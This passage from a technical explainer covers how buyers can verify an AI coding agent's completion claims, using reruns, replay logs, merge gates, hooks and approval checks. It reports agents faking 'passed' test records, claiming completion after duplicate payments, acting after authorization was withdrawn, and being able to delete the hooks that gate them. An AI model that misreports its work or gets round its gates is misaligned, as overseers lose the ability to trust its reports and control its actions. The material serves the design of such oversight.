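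The operator would therefore do better to prove only the check on the delivered commit. Even that can take a lot of computation if the full test suite loads large libraries, so the operator might prove only the checks on the contract's four dates, which is a narrower claim than "every test in T passed". The proof is most useful when the code has to stay secret, because a buyer who already has the commit and the tests can usually rerun the tests with much less computation.

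## Replaying the work or the check on another machine

A buyer who has the commit and the tests can check "all tests pass" by running the tests. Developers call this replay, but they use the same word for three other procedures:

| Procedure | What runs again | What it can refute for the date parser |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Nothing | A report that contradicts the log, such as "all tests pass" after a line reading "1 failed" |
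| Recorded replay | The code around the model, with model and tool responses taken from the log | The claim that this code and these responses led to the recorded actions |
| Live rerun | The whole agent, with new model and tool calls | The claim that the agent fixes this bug every time |
| Check rerun | Only the tests, on the delivered commit | The claim that commit D passes the tests |

Rerunning the check is usually enough to support a claim that the agent completed an artifact, because the result does not depend on the operator's log. Reading the log or replaying the recorded run can miss a forgery, because neither method tests whether the log's contents are true. Rerunning the work live produces a different commit, which may be right even when D is wrong.

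Rerunning a check doesn't help verify claims about how the agent did the work, such as "I read all 240 proofs", because the artifact may look the same whether or not the agent read them. Rerunning is also weaker evidence when the check's inputs come from the log, as when a verifier recomputes an answer from tool receipts.

### Why a live rerun gives different results

Hosted models often answer the same request differently. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, the main model returned a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical calls.

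Rounding is one reason a hosted model's output can vary. Computers round as they add decimals, so the order of addition can change the result. A model server groups requests from many users into batches, and the batch size affects how the graphics chip splits up and orders long sums. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), considers this the main reason that hosted models vary, since the batch size depends on how busy the server is. If two possible next words have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digits can decide which one the model picks. Everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice, including an agent's commands.

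The company's remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the server programs SGLang and vLLM both use this method, but it is slow. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in the output of Llama-3 models on H100 chips. In a test in *LLM-42*, making just one of 11 simultaneous requests repeatable cut the server's output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding batches to fixed shapes, which slows the server less. Most routines in its software give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch keeps its shape.

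These methods make results repeatable on one installation, but the buyer's machine may still produce different results from the operator's. The guarantee in *BlockLock* (2026) treats each type of graphics chip as a separate deployment. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) warns that two programs can each be perfectly repeatable and still produce different outputs from each other. The ReproFuse system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) did produce identical bits on three generations of Nvidia chips, though the reported result covers a model's linear layers and not its full output.

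Besides arithmetic, the server's scheduler and its cache of earlier requests also affect what the chip computes, as *Vosti* (2026) points out. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), repeating runs with caching on changed the agent's path in 8.8% to 77.5% of episodes, depending on the setup. When one layer of the cache was switched off in one of these setups, 79 of 80 episodes matched. The exception was the first episode, which had started with an empty cache in the first run.

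If the model, software and chip are fixed, a verifier can rerun the model once and compare the outputs exactly, according to *DiFR* (2025). A buyer who uses a hosted model controls none of the three. Providers may update a model or replace its low-level code without notice, as *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks words, but setting it to zero may not help. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation, which states that its reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it.

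Tools also add variation. A web page may have changed since the first run, or the package server may now offer a newer calendar library. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) therefore separates reruns that call the tools again from reruns that use frozen tool responses. In one setup, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 synthetic data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For one faulty trade record, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that alerts a person.

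The number of runs affects such figures. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the runs are independent, the chance that *k* runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ,

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight.

Differences between runs can matter in practice. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated clinical tasks under identical conditions. In one setup with a Llama model, the agent's orders differed between runs in 28 of the 43 tasks where it placed any. The medication differed in five of those 28 tasks and the dose in three.

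A buyer can therefore use a live rerun to judge how reliable an agent is, which may help in choosing an operator. But commit D may still be correct even if a second run fails to fix the parser.

### Replaying an agent from its recorded responses

A recorded replay avoids this variation by not calling the model. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, software that stores each model response under a digest of the whole request:

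key = H(system message, user messages, model name, tool definitions, output format).

For a tool call, the key consists of the tool's name and a digest of its arguments. During replay, the software computes the key for each new request and returns the stored response whose key matches.

If someone changes one word of the parser agent's instructions, the key changes and no stored response matches. Software can then do one of three things:

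- *Stop.* ActiveGraph's strict mode compares the new run with the recorded one event by event, and stops at the first difference.
- *Make a new call.* ActiveGraph's permissive mode sends the unmatched request to the model, so the rest of the run is partly new.
- *Make up a response.* *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, finds the eight most similar stored calls and has a model write a plausible reply. It keeps these replies separate from the real ones.

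Only stopping suits a buyer, because the other two options produce a run that never took place. But harmless differences, such as another spelling of a city's name, also stop the replay.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) matches responses by position instead, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third recorded response. This reveals an extra or missing call, but not a change in the order of calls to different tools.

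Returning a recorded response also doesn't repeat the tool's effects. If the agent edited the parser with a shell command, the replay returns the command's output but leaves the file unchanged. *AgentRewind* (2026), which lets an agent go back to an earlier step, therefore restores the files from a saved commit.

For the buyer, the bigger problem is that the replay doesn't run the tests. If the log contains the reply "225 passed", the replay returns "225 passed", whatever the code does. Chawla and Koul recorded six incidents in which a simulated agent's tool did something unsafe. In one, the agent was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. When every response came from the record, the replay detected none of the changes. When the tool ran live and the model's decision to call it came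 from the record, the replay detected 51, including every change that let the unsafe action through again. Most of the other changes made no difference on the recorded input.

For the date parser, the equivalent would be to take the agent's edits from the record and run the test command live. The delivered commit already contains those edits, so this amounts to rerunning the check.

### What a replay system can promise

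Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes an open-source recorder for agent runs. It has five replay modes, and only two of them run the recorded command again:

| Mode | What it does | Runs the command? |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Opens the record for inspection | No |
| Semantic | Scores the recorded responses by similarity of wording | No |
| Exact | Reports whether the run had a fixed environment and a seed for every model call | No |
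| Mocked | Uses recorded model and tool responses | Yes |
| Intervention | Replaces some responses to see what would have changed (experimental) | Yes |

The name "exact" could mislead a buyer, because this mode only reports whether a run meets the conditions for an exact replay. Seyedkazemi Ardebili does not claim that NovaFabric can exactly repeat calls to a hosted model.

By default, a mocked replay fails if a request has no recorded response or if a recorded response goes unused. Exit code 1 generally means that the replay failed. Code 2 means that nothing ran because the environment didn't match or a file was unusable, and code 124 means that the command took longer than ten minutes. Only code 1 could be a reason to dispute a delivery, and the buyer should first look at what failed.

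A call with no recorded response could change a real system if it ran live. NovaFabric classifies such calls by their possible effects and blocks any that could have an effect, unless the user has allowed that class. It reports network connections but doesn't block them, so the buyer should disconnect the network separately.

Privacy settings can also prevent a replay. At the lower recording levels, NovaFabric keeps only digests of some tool results, but a replay needs the results themselves.

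### When the output matches but the state does not

A replay can go wrong even when it makes no model calls, as Liu and Lu found in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (November 2026). They took 147 old runs by a GPT-4o agent in AppWorld, the simulated collection of personal apps, selected all 71 that had failed, and reran the recorded code unchanged.

The replays used two settings. One followed the declared configuration, which included a fixed seed for the random number generator. The other also reset the generator to that seed before every interaction. Each run was replayed twice per setting, for 284 replays in total, and counted as reproduced only if both replays matched the record.

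| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the top row comes from harmless differences in printed text. Under the declared settings, 25 of the 29 rejected runs printed different expiry times for login tokens, the codes that keep a user signed in. When Liu and Lu let the code continue, 24 of the 25 ended with the right database changes and verdict, and one did not finish. The other four rejected runs printed the right output and received the right verdict, but left different data in the phone app.

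One run passed every check under both settings, even though the settings produced different login tokens. Its 20 logins produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings, but resetting the generator each time produced the same token 20 times, as in the original run. Liu and Lu then added a step that logged out with the latest token and tried to create a playlist with the first one. This worked when the tokens were different, but the app refused when they were all the same, because logging out had canceled the only token.

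In a separate test on the same run, the researchers requested a password reset. Both versions returned the same success message but stored different data, because their random number generators were in different states. Once the researchers set both generators to the same state, the difference disappeared.

These differences appeared in one run in an old version of AppWorld, and a check of 12 runs on another benchmark found none, so the study can't show how common they are. It does show that a report that "the replay matched" is incomplete unless it states what was compared. If a completion contract accepts replay as evidence, it should list the outputs, files and database tables that must match.

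### What the record has to contain

Many records may lack what a rerun needs. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, lists six requirements for rerunning a recorded decision under changed conditions, such as different permissions:

1. The exact model version.
2. Everything the model had in front of it.
3. The random seed, or stated limits on how much results may vary.
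4. What any monitoring system could see.
5. The permissions and policy in force.
6. A way to rebuild the environment and the effects of the tools.

None of the four records that Solozobov scored in July 2026 met these requirements, but none could have passed in full, because the scoring software could not rate policy information above "partial". The software tested only the model version, part of the policy requirement, and whether the record linked back to the run. One record was synthetic, but none of the three real ones identified the exact model version.

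To replay a run, a checker must have all the files and be able to tell which is which. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with QuantHarness, a system in which agents write trading strategies. An AI auditor had to find the evidence in 44 run records. A program then repeated the validation and the backtest (a trial on past market data), and used the saved approval to work out whether the system should have accepted the strategy.

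All 44 replays succeeded when the files were labeled and sorted by stage of work. None succeeded when the same files had numbers instead of names, or when only the final files were available. The auditor was limited to twelve lookups per record, and only the sorted version let it fetch several files in one lookup. With more lookups, it might have succeeded with the numbered files, but it could not have recovered the files missing from the final-only version.

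A replay can succeed even when the original decision was wrong. In 14 of the 44 records, Mao and colleagues had altered the strategy after its approval and switched off the check that would have caught the change. The replays reproduced the improper acceptances, and the researchers correctly counted them as successes because they were testing whether the record could explain the outcome.

### Rerunning the parser's tests

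Rerunning the check requires far less than replaying the agent's work, but the buyer still has to fix the conditions it runs under. Some belong in the environment that the contract identifies by digest E, and the rest belong in the test command.

| What to fix | How | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Source and tests | Copy commit D and test files T into an empty folder | A leftover patch on the host makes the tests pass |
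| Libraries | Give the exact version and digest of each, including libraries that other libraries need | A newer calendar library changes the result |
| Container, the packaged system the tests run in | Name it by digest and state the processor type | A label such as "latest" points to different files next month |
| Clock | Set the date, time and time zone | A test that adds a year to today's date fails only on 29 February |
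| Network | Turn it off, or supply saved replies | A web service has changed since the first run |
| Randomness | Set the seeds and the order of the tests | A test passes only if another test runs before it |
| Limits | Set the processor, memory and time limits | A slow machine stops the tests early |

The fixed clock applies only inside the tests. The test service still has to put the real time in its signed record, because otherwise the buyer can't enforce the contract's 24-hour limit.

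Liu and Lu's setup is a useful model. They ran each replay in a container with no network, read-only inputs, two processors, 4 gigabytes of memory and a time limit. For the second benchmark, they also checked 181 installed files against the digests in a specific commit. The AppWorld run that did not finish still timed out when they raised the limit to ten minutes, so they recorded its result as unknown. The parser's buyer should also record a test run that times out as unknown, because it has neither passed nor failed.

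Even with all this fixed, some tests may be flaky, which means that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on identical code. Chawla and Koul mention changing conditions and the order of execution as causes. Flaky tests make both strict and lenient rules unfair. Suppose one test fails at random in a tenth of runs. A contract that demands a single clean run will then reject a correct commit 10% of the time. But if the contract allows three tries and accepts any pass, a real bug that appears in half of all runs will get through with probability

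1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

It is better to find flaky tests before the work starts. The buyer can run the suite 20 times on the original code and look for tests with mixed results. The new tests for 29 February should fail every time at this stage, so they are not flaky. A test that fails a tenth of the time has about an 88% chance of showing mixed results in 20 runs. The buyer can then repair any flaky test, often by using a fixed clock, seed or order, or remove it before computing the digest T.

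If a flaky test is too important to remove and too hard to repair, the contract can set how many times to run it and how many runs must pass. The test service must then report every run, including failures.

If the buyer's result differs from the operator's, the buyer should compare the digests and settings before accusing anyone. If the digests and settings match, a few more runs can show whether the test is flaky.

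### Why a payment or message cannot be rerun

Running the tests again changes nothing outside the test machine, but paying the €400 invoice again costs another €400. A refund does not fully undo the mistake, because the customer has still been charged twice, and an email cannot be taken back once it has been sent.

Agents face a similar problem during the work, when a payment request times out and they don't know whether it went through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied this in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and social media. When only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked the result before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate,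 the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Li proves that more careful checking can't solve this unless there is a known limit on the delay. Suppose an agent sees a timeout, finds no payment in the bank's ledger, and sends the request again within time T. This is the right decision if the first request was lost. But the first request may instead be delayed by a time δ, and the ledger may take a time λ to show new payments. If

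δ > T + λ,

the agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases until it sends the second request. It therefore makes the same decision, and the bank pays twice.

An idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request, prevents this. The service carries out at most one request with a given key, and if the agent sends the request again with the same key, the service returns the original result. When Li let every action that changes something accept such a key, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that had left out the key at first or changed it when they retried.

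Such a key makes it safe to retry a payment that should still go through, but repeating the request is not a safe way to check whether the invoice was paid. If the agent never paid it, the repeated request would pay it. The buyer still needs the bank's own record, and should allow for any delay in updating it.

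## Gates that refuse a completion claim without evidence

A gate blocks the merge or payment until the evidence has passed, because a rerun that reveals a failing test is of little use to the buyer if someone has already merged the commit and paid the operator.

### How a gate reaches a decision

For the date parser, the gate could be a program on the buyer's code server that works like this:

1. The agent proposes that the task is done and names commit D.
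2. The gate loads the completion contract from a place the agent cannot write to.
3. It looks up the evidence that the contract lists, such as the signed test result and the maintainer's approval.
4. It computes the digest of the delivered commit and compares it with the digest in each record. It also checks the signatures, times and results.
5. It accepts the claim, returns the task to the agent with reasons, or refuses it and alerts a person.

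If the agent has made a new commit, D′, since the tests ran, the gate returns the task with the reason "no test result for D′", and the agent can request a new test run.

Returning a task to the agent makes sense only if the agent can fix the problem. When a gate can't read a file, either the agent wrote a bad file or the gate's settings are damaged, and the error may look the same. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tells the two cases apart by who owns the faulty file. Before the run, each task declares which files the agent must not touch. A fault in one of the agent's files counts against the work, while a fault in a protected file means the checker is broken. In *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026), a read-only verifier refuses the claim when the case remains unclear.

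A gate also has to check where its evidence came from. During the development of *Nidus* (2026), a system for AI-assisted engineering, an agent submitted records marked `status=passed` for features it had never tested. A gate that checked only that field would have accepted them.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

An operator can tell an agent to run every test before reporting completion, but the instruction doesn't stop the agent from reporting completion without running them. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a similar instruction with five models. The prompt stated the rule for when an action was authorized, and the authorization then changed during the task. Without a notice of the change, all five models usually completed the task anyway, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. Timely notices prevented nearly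 all unauthorized actions by three of the models, and fewer by the other two.

In another experiment, agents fixed bugs, ran the tests and published the result, but someone had withdrawn the approval to publish to production. All 12 unauthorized publications went through when the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, and none did when it also checked the approval. In 11 of the 12 cases where the agents had received no notice, they then published to a test site for which they had separate permission.

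Sometimes even a perfectly obedient model cannot follow the rule. In tests with LangChain, a framework for building agents, the approval changed after the model requested a write but before the software carried it out, so the model had no chance to react. A check in the receiving service refused 28 such writes, which went through in matching runs without the check.

### Where gates sit

| Place | What the gate can block | Who can usually remove it | What can still go wrong |
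|---|---|---|---|
| Stop hook, a program that runs when the agent tries to finish | The agent ending its work | The operator, or an agent that can edit the settings | The code changes after the agent stops |
| Continuous integration, a service that tests each new commit | Later automatic steps that need its result | Anyone who can edit the workflow | Someone merges without waiting for the result |
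| Merge rule | Adding the commit to the main branch | The repository's administrators | The running system has a different library |
| Deployment check | Starting the new version | The servers' administrators | The check covers the package's origin but not its behavior |

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists two events in its coding agent Claude Code where a hook can act as a gate. "Stop" occurs when Claude finishes responding, and "TaskCompleted" occurs when it is about to mark a task complete. If a hook on either event exits with code 2, Claude has to keep working. Anthropic also describes a flag that shows whether an earlier stop hook has already sent Claude back to work, which the hook can read to avoid an endless loop.

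A project can keep its hooks in a settings file inside the repository, but an agent with permission to edit the file could remove them. An operator can instead put hooks in managed settings, which users and projects cannot switch off. This helps the operator control its agents, but doesn't protect the buyer from the operator, who manages those settings.

A hook must also cover every way an agent can produce the same effect. In Claude Code, a hook that runs after the file-editing tools does not run when a shell command rewrites the same file. Even when it does run, the edit has already happened, so a gate has to run before the step it controls.

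Koch notes that deployment checks are common in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. They can reject a package with the wrong signature, but they don't normally check whether the original task's requirements were met. For the parser, the buyer's best gate is therefore the merge rule, because the buyer controls the repository and can look up both the contract and the test result. The operator's stop hook can still catch honest mistakes before delivery.

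### Proof-or-Stop

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, July 2026) applies gates throughout a coding job. It treats "reviewed", "tested", "done" and "ready to merge" as claims. To move a task into one of these states, the agent needs fresh evidence that a program can verify and that is tied to the current state of the tracked source files. If the agent edits one of those files after the review, the task no longer counts as reviewed. As with MewDesign's closure rule, a change outside the tracked files would need a separate check.

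According to Proof-or-Stop's project page, an agent without enough evidence has to repair the work, "degrade honestly" or stop. "Proof" here means evidence that the gate accepts under stated trust assumptions, not proof that the program is correct.

The system protects its receipts with a key stored on the local machine. In tests with 18 classes of tampering, it rejected every altered bundle. The completion engine also passed all ten of its test scenarios without wrongly reporting "done". As with the receipts described earlier, the key protects only against someone who cannot use it. BeforeDone, a small stop-hook tool that also keeps its key locally, warns that a malicious process with the same access can create a consistent passing record. A verdict protected by a local key is therefore weak evidence outside the host.

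The main experiment compared several ways of controlling an agent over 9,240 runs. The researchers counted deliveries that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, in runs where they had deliberately introduced a problem:

| Control | Visible pass, hidden failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop with a limit on computation | 31 of 1,800 | 1.7% |
| Loop with a reviewer whose advice was not binding | 14 of 1,800 | 0.8% |
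| Gated loop, which had to satisfy the reviewer | 2 of 1,800 | 0.1% |

In a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, the gate improved the result by 1.6 percentage points over the simple loop, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 2.5. The gated loop used almost as many tokens as the loop with the non-binding reviewer, which suggests that making the review binding helped beyond the effect of having a reviewer.

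The gate prevented 29 bad deliveries in 1,800 runs, or about one in 62. The experiment used one model family and only 24 tasks, so results could differ a lot on other tasks. The researchers also used the system on their own project, covering 565 pieces of work and 1,007 review findings, but had no outside project for comparison. As of August 2026, the code was still being prepared for release, according to the project page.

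### When a gate accepts broken work

A gate may show no false accepts in a test only because it has already been adjusted to the faults in that test. Bhardwaj and his co-authors examined the gates in their own catalogue of agent tasks, which had passed review and shipped, and found 47 that could accept work without really checking it.

Some of these gates passed because the thing they were meant to check was missing. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations to a list of known case reports, so it never checked invented cases from unknown reports.

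In a related fault, which the researchers call self-attestation, the gate relies on a value from the work under review. For example, the parser's gate might compare the test result with a commit digest that the agent wrote in its report. The gate should compute that digest from the delivered files instead.

After repairing their gates, the researchers tested them on 209 deliberately broken pieces of work. The gates accepted none, so the 95% interval for the false-accept rate has an upper bound of 1.8%. When the researchers broke the work in new ways without changing the gates, the false-accept rate rose to 23.3%. The gates did better on the earlier faults because those faults had guided the repairs. Proof-or-Stop could have the same problem with a nineteenth class of tampering.

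As with flaky tests, each retry also gives broken work another chance to get through. If every attempt is wrong, and the gate independently accepts wrong work with probability α, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

With α = 5% and ten attempts, this is 40%. Real attempts are rarely independent, but the calculation shows why a gate needs a limit on retries. A limit also controls the cost. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a later failure can send work back to an earlier step at most R times in the whole job, the number of attempts cannot exceed

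(R + 1) × (the sum of the attempt limits for all steps).

If coding allows three attempts, documentation allows two and R is 2, the job can use at most 15 attempts. R has to apply to the whole job, because if each step had its own allowance and a repair restored it, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever.

### LoopSkill: correct patches that never finished

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system, and its results show that strictness can have drawbacks. One agent assigns the work, another edits the code, and a third reviews the patch but may not change it. Only a program called the State Gateway can update the official record of the task. It accepts a report only if the report matches the current assignment, the exact patch and the current version of the record. To finish, the system must also confirm that the scheduled trigger that keeps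 the agents working has paused. The Gateway then issues a final acknowledgement.

The researchers compared LoopSkill with two simpler setups on 20 real software issues. They gave each run 30 minutes, then froze whatever patch existed and ran hidden tests on it, whether or not the workflow had finished.

| Setup | Patches that passed the hidden tests | Final acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 (70%) | Not part of the setup |
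| Coding agent with an independent reviewer | 11 of 19 (58%) | Not part of the setup |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 (37%) | 0 of 19 |

Two runs have no score because the agents had been exposed to an earlier solution or to private material. LoopSkill and the reviewer setup both have scores on 18 tasks. They had the same outcome on 14, and the reviewer setup did better on the other four. If the setups were equally good, the chance of all four differences favoring the same one would be

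2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5%,

so this difference could easily be luck. The ordinary agent did better than LoopSkill on six tasks and never did worse, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

Those percentages need caution because Zhao and colleagues cut the study short after seeing interim results. They had planned 140 runs on 60 tasks but reduced this to 60 runs on 20 tasks, citing time, resources and doubts about whether the study fitted its purpose. They had chosen the 20 tasks earlier without looking at outcomes, which removes one possible source of bias, but researchers who see interim results may still stop when those results happen to look striking, even without intending to. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the study exploratory and do not claim it confirms a difference.

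The 30-minute budget included all the time LoopSkill spent on assignments, reports and review, so the test was a fair comparison of complete systems on short repairs. It is weak evidence about jobs that last many hours, where a durable record might help more but would also have more chances to fail.

None of the 19 workflows finished, although seven had produced a correct patch. The researchers grouped the causes after the fact:

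- Eight failed because the report or its digest did not match the patch in the required form.
- Six failed during setup, for example because a task identifier was wrong.
- Three ran out of attempts to recover a message that might or might not have arrived.
- Two broke a rule of the protocol or tried to read a forbidden file.

Many of these failures came from steps that had little to do with fixing the bug, such as copying long identifiers and choosing among separate digests for an evidence file, the patch and the report. Zhao and colleagues recommend that ordinary software fill in these values, leaving the model to decide how to repair the code. That would make the gate easier to satisfy without weakening its checks.

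### How strict a gate should be

The experiments with Proof-or-Stop and LoopSkill do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Huang's team counted bad deliveries that got through. Zhao's team counted correct patches and finished workflows but not invalid claims, so their results can't be used to calculate a false-accept rate. That rate alone would not show whether a gate is useful, since a gate that refuses every claim accepts no bad ones.

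Suppose an agent makes 100 deliveries, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong:

| Gate | Correct deliveries accepted | Wrong deliveries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 78 | 4 |
| Strict | 60 | 1 |

The strict gate stops three more wrong deliveries but delays 18 more correct ones. It is worth using only if a wrong delivery does more than six times as much harm as delaying a correct one. That may be true for a payment but not for a small website change that is easy to undo.

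Better evidence can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. In simulated tasks, Evidence-Carrying Termination, which recomputes answers from tool receipts, prevented unsupported answers without reducing how much work was finished. By contrast, adding an AI reviewer that can block completion but cannot overrule a failed check, as in EvidenceNet, can stop more bad work but may also stop good work. An agent that misleads the reviewer still has to pass the fixed checks.

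How strict a gate can be also depends on who uses it. The small stop-hook tool claimproof lets the agent finish if the hook receives malformed input, because developers quickly delete a hook that blocks every turn. That may be sensible on a developer's own machine, but the buyer's merge gate should reject malformed evidence, since a dishonest operator could send it on purpose.

### Checking again just before the step

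A gate's decision can become outdated within seconds. Suppose commit D passes all tests when combined with version M of the buyer's main branch. Before the gate merges D, someone else merges an upgrade to the calendar library, which moves the main branch to M′. D is unchanged and the test result is recent, but nobody has tested D with M′.

A team of agents in *Relic* (2026) adopted a rule for this problem. The owner of a change has to record the current main version and a passing test result immediately before merging, and any movement of the main branch invalidates them. This shortens the gap but does not close it, because the branch can still move between the record and the merge. The code server should therefore check and merge in one indivisible step:

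merge D only if the main branch is still M.

If the condition fails, the gate runs the tests again on the new combination. MewDesign's coordination system still has a gap of this kind. Pang and colleagues report a possible race between reading the approved version and writing the change.

Approvals need the same final check. In Pang and colleagues' system, an approval *r* is valid in the repository's current state G only if

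trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ not r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G).

A trusted person must have approved this action, on this target, for the current version H(G), and the approval must be unused and still current. A maintainer's approval to put D on a test site would not allow the agent to put D into production or to use the approval twice.

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security flaws of this general kind, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the software did something the approval had not covered. In the other five, an approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed, for example after someone rewrote an approved script.

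A gate that checks each fact separately can still reach the wrong answer. Suppose a maintainer approves D for main version M, then approves it for M′ and withdraws that second approval. If M′ is the current version, the gate might combine the first approval, which is still active, with the record of the second, which names M′. Both records are genuine, but no active approval covers M′. Santos-Grueiro's gate avoids this by requiring one complete set of evidence in which every part refers to the same approval.

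The approval may also be on a different server from the code, so no single operation can check both. In that case, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact action, which the code server uses up as it writes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the full evidence check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

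Koch recommends a similar final check before any merge, deployment or other important step. It covers the artifact's digest, the policy, the permitted action and whether anyone has revoked or already used the approval.

### Who may grant an exception

A strict gate will sometimes block work that the buyer wants anyway. If the parser fails a test for two-digit years but fixes a serious problem with leap days, the buyer may choose to merge it. Koch separates five decisions that people often call "approving an exception":

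| Decision | What it would mean for the parser |
|---|---|
| Waiver | The two-digit-year test does not apply to this commit until Friday |
| Concession | The buyer accepts this known failure in this commit |
| Dispensation | The operator still has to pass the test, but may do so next week |
| Acceptance of remaining risk | The buyer accepts the possible consequences, but the test still counts as failed |
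| Deferral | Nobody has decided yet, so the gate stays closed |

An exception should name the exact commit, the requirement and an end date, and come from someone whose identity the gate can verify. The gate records "waived" instead of "pass", so a later auditor can see what the buyer skipped. Under Koch's rules, nobody may waive the checks on identity, the integrity of the receipts, the integrity of the gate, or the match between evidence and artifact. Without these checks, the gate could not determine which commit the exception was for.

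Neither the agent nor the operator should grant exceptions to the buyer's contract. Koch ranks reviewers from least to most independent: an agent checking its own work, a fresh context, a separate role, an authenticated party that cannot change the work or the criteria, and an independent organization. For the parser, any exceptions should come from a maintainer on the buyer's side.

*Assay* (2026), a system that tracks claims about AI-assisted code, prevents anyone from approving their own claim. If a reviewer objects, the author must either strengthen the claim or name the harm the requested change would cause. After three objections, only a person can settle the dispute. If the code has changed in the meantime, someone must support the claim again before a reviewer can accept it.

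The gate also has to verify that a person made the decision. At MewDesign, the automation writes through a person's GitHub account, and readers of the public record can't reliably tell its messages from that person's. If that account can also grant approvals, a message from the agent could look like a maintainer's consent. The buyer should give agents separate accounts and require the maintainer to approve exceptions with a key or device that no agent can use.

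## Joining the parts: a complete proof and where it still fails

To decide whether to merge and pay for the date parser, the buyer's gate needs a contract, a signed test result, a log entry, a hardware report and a rerun that all concern the same delivery. Each of these can be valid even if it belongs to a different delivery.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a verifier detects such swaps. Agents answered questions from documents, and each answer came with a cited passage and a log of the run. The researchers moved parts from one record to another. When the citation and the log were separate records, the verifier detected 18% of the transplanted claims. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%. When one digest covered the claim, its position in the answer, the cited passage and the log, the verifier detected 99%.

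### One proof for the date parser

The parser's evidence can use the same idea. No existing system supplies the proof below as a package, but all its parts exist.

Before the tests run, the buyer sends the outside test service a random number *n*. The service runs the tests and writes a result record R:

```
R   contract C, commit D, test files T, environment E, number n,
    run 1 on this commit, 225 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped, 14:05
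```

Three statements then refer to this record:

```
signature         Sign(K; R)
log proof         the public log contains Sign(K; R)
hardware report   Sign(chip's key; software measurements, H(R))
```

The digest H(R) ties the hardware report to this result. The buyer's verifier goes through the evidence in this order:

| Step | What the verifier does | What a pass adds | What the buyer still assumes |
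|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contract | Compares C with the digest of the buyer's own copy | The result concerns the agreed claim | The contract asks for the right things |
| 2. Artifact | Recomputes D, T and E from the files | The result concerns this code, these tests and these libraries | The environment resembles the one where the parser will run |
| 3. Signer | Checks the signature with the key saved alongside the contract | The test service issued R | The service ran the tests and is independent of the operator |
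| 4. Log entry | Checks the log proof and time, and searches for other results on D | R has an outside date, and registered failures come to light | The service registers every run, and the search finds them all |
| 5. Host attestation | Checks the chip's signature, the measurements and H(R) | The reviewed test program produced R | The chip is sound, and no other program can request a report in its name |
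| 6. Check rerun | Runs T on D in environment E, with no network | The tests pass on the buyer's machine | That machine is sound, and the tests are not flaky |
| 7. Verdict | Returns "accepted", "refused" or "undetermined" with reasons | The gate can act, and an auditor can review the decision | The verifier itself has no serious bug |

The quick steps come first. In tests by Hu and colleagues, rechecking a stored record took about 1.3 milliseconds, while rerunning the work took 17 seconds. The first five steps also let the buyer reject mismatched evidence before running a stranger's code.

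Once the rerun succeeds, the buyer knows the tests pass and doesn't have to trust the service, the log or the chip. Steps 3 to 5 still matter to an auditor who arrives after the environment is gone, and to a buyer who can't see the source code. They also give the buyer a second result to compare with the rerun. If the two results differ even though the digests match, the verdict should be "undetermined" until the buyer has checked for flaky tests.

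The gate, the buyer and any later auditor should use the same verifier. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a flaw caused by mismatched verifiers in NovaFabric, the recorder for agent runs. Before a recent release, one of its web functions could report a tampered bundle as valid because it did not run the same checks as the command-line tool.

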